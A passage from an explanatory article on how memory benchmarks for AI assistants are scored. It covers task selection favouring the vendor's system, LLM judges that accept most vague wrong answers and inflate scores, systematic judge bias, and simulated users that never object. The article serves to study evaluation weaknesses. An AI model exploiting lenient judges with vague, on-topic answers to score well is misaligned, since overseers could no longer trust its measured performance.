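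The researchers kept a task only if Luna passed it twice with the relevant messages and failed it twice without them. This is the same check as Amina's run without the rule, and it removes tasks that an agent could pass by luck. It also favours Luna, since it leaves out any task that Luna couldn't do. The researchers work for Mem0, whose product ranked first with two of the three models.

### When a model marks the answers

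Most of these scores depend on another model's judgement. To test LoCoMo's usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, penfieldlabs gave it deliberately wrong answers. It caught about 89% of wrong names and dates, but accepted 62.8% of vague answers that were on the right topic and missed every detail. If a judge accepts a share b of right answers and a share a of wrong ones, a system that is right with probability p will score

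bp + a(1 − p)

If a grader accepts every right answer (b = 1) and 62.8% of wrong ones (a = 0.628), a system that is right half the time scores 81%. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every wrong answer is vague.

Judges do better on simple decisions, such as whether a rule is present, which was all the judge in the compaction study had to decide. In *A-TMA* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on 93% of answers when they rated each one as acceptable or not, but on 72% of the LoCoMo answers when they could also give partial credit.

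The judges' errors tend to follow a pattern, so asking more questions won't average them out. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of memory, found that one judge was too lenient towards wrong answers and another was mostly too harsh. In *EvalMem* (2026), the few disagreements between the judge and people included some over long answers that contained both the correct fact and outdated details, as a letter would if it opened with "Dear members" and closed by thanking "our donors".

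Amina can check many of her rules without a judge. She can search the text for "donors" and look in the email log to see whether the assistant sent anything before she replied. If she uses a judge to assess something like tone, she should mark a sample herself without seeing its verdicts and include a few letters that she has deliberately spoiled.

### Users who never forget what they said

Models also play the users in most of these tests. Rathi and colleagues warn that generated histories may lack the variety of real writing. Their agents also process the whole history before the first task, with no new conversations between tasks. In LongMemEval, people edited the generated conversations to sound more natural, but the transcript is fixed, so the tested assistant never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. The simulated users in the split-request experiment rarely objected to a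 wrong answer.

These simplifications can raise scores, because a clear, consistent user makes rules easier to save, or lower them, because a user who never complains gives the assistant fewer chances to recover. Amina's old sessions are better material because she can reuse her messages as she typed them, including the half-finished ones and the three-word correction.
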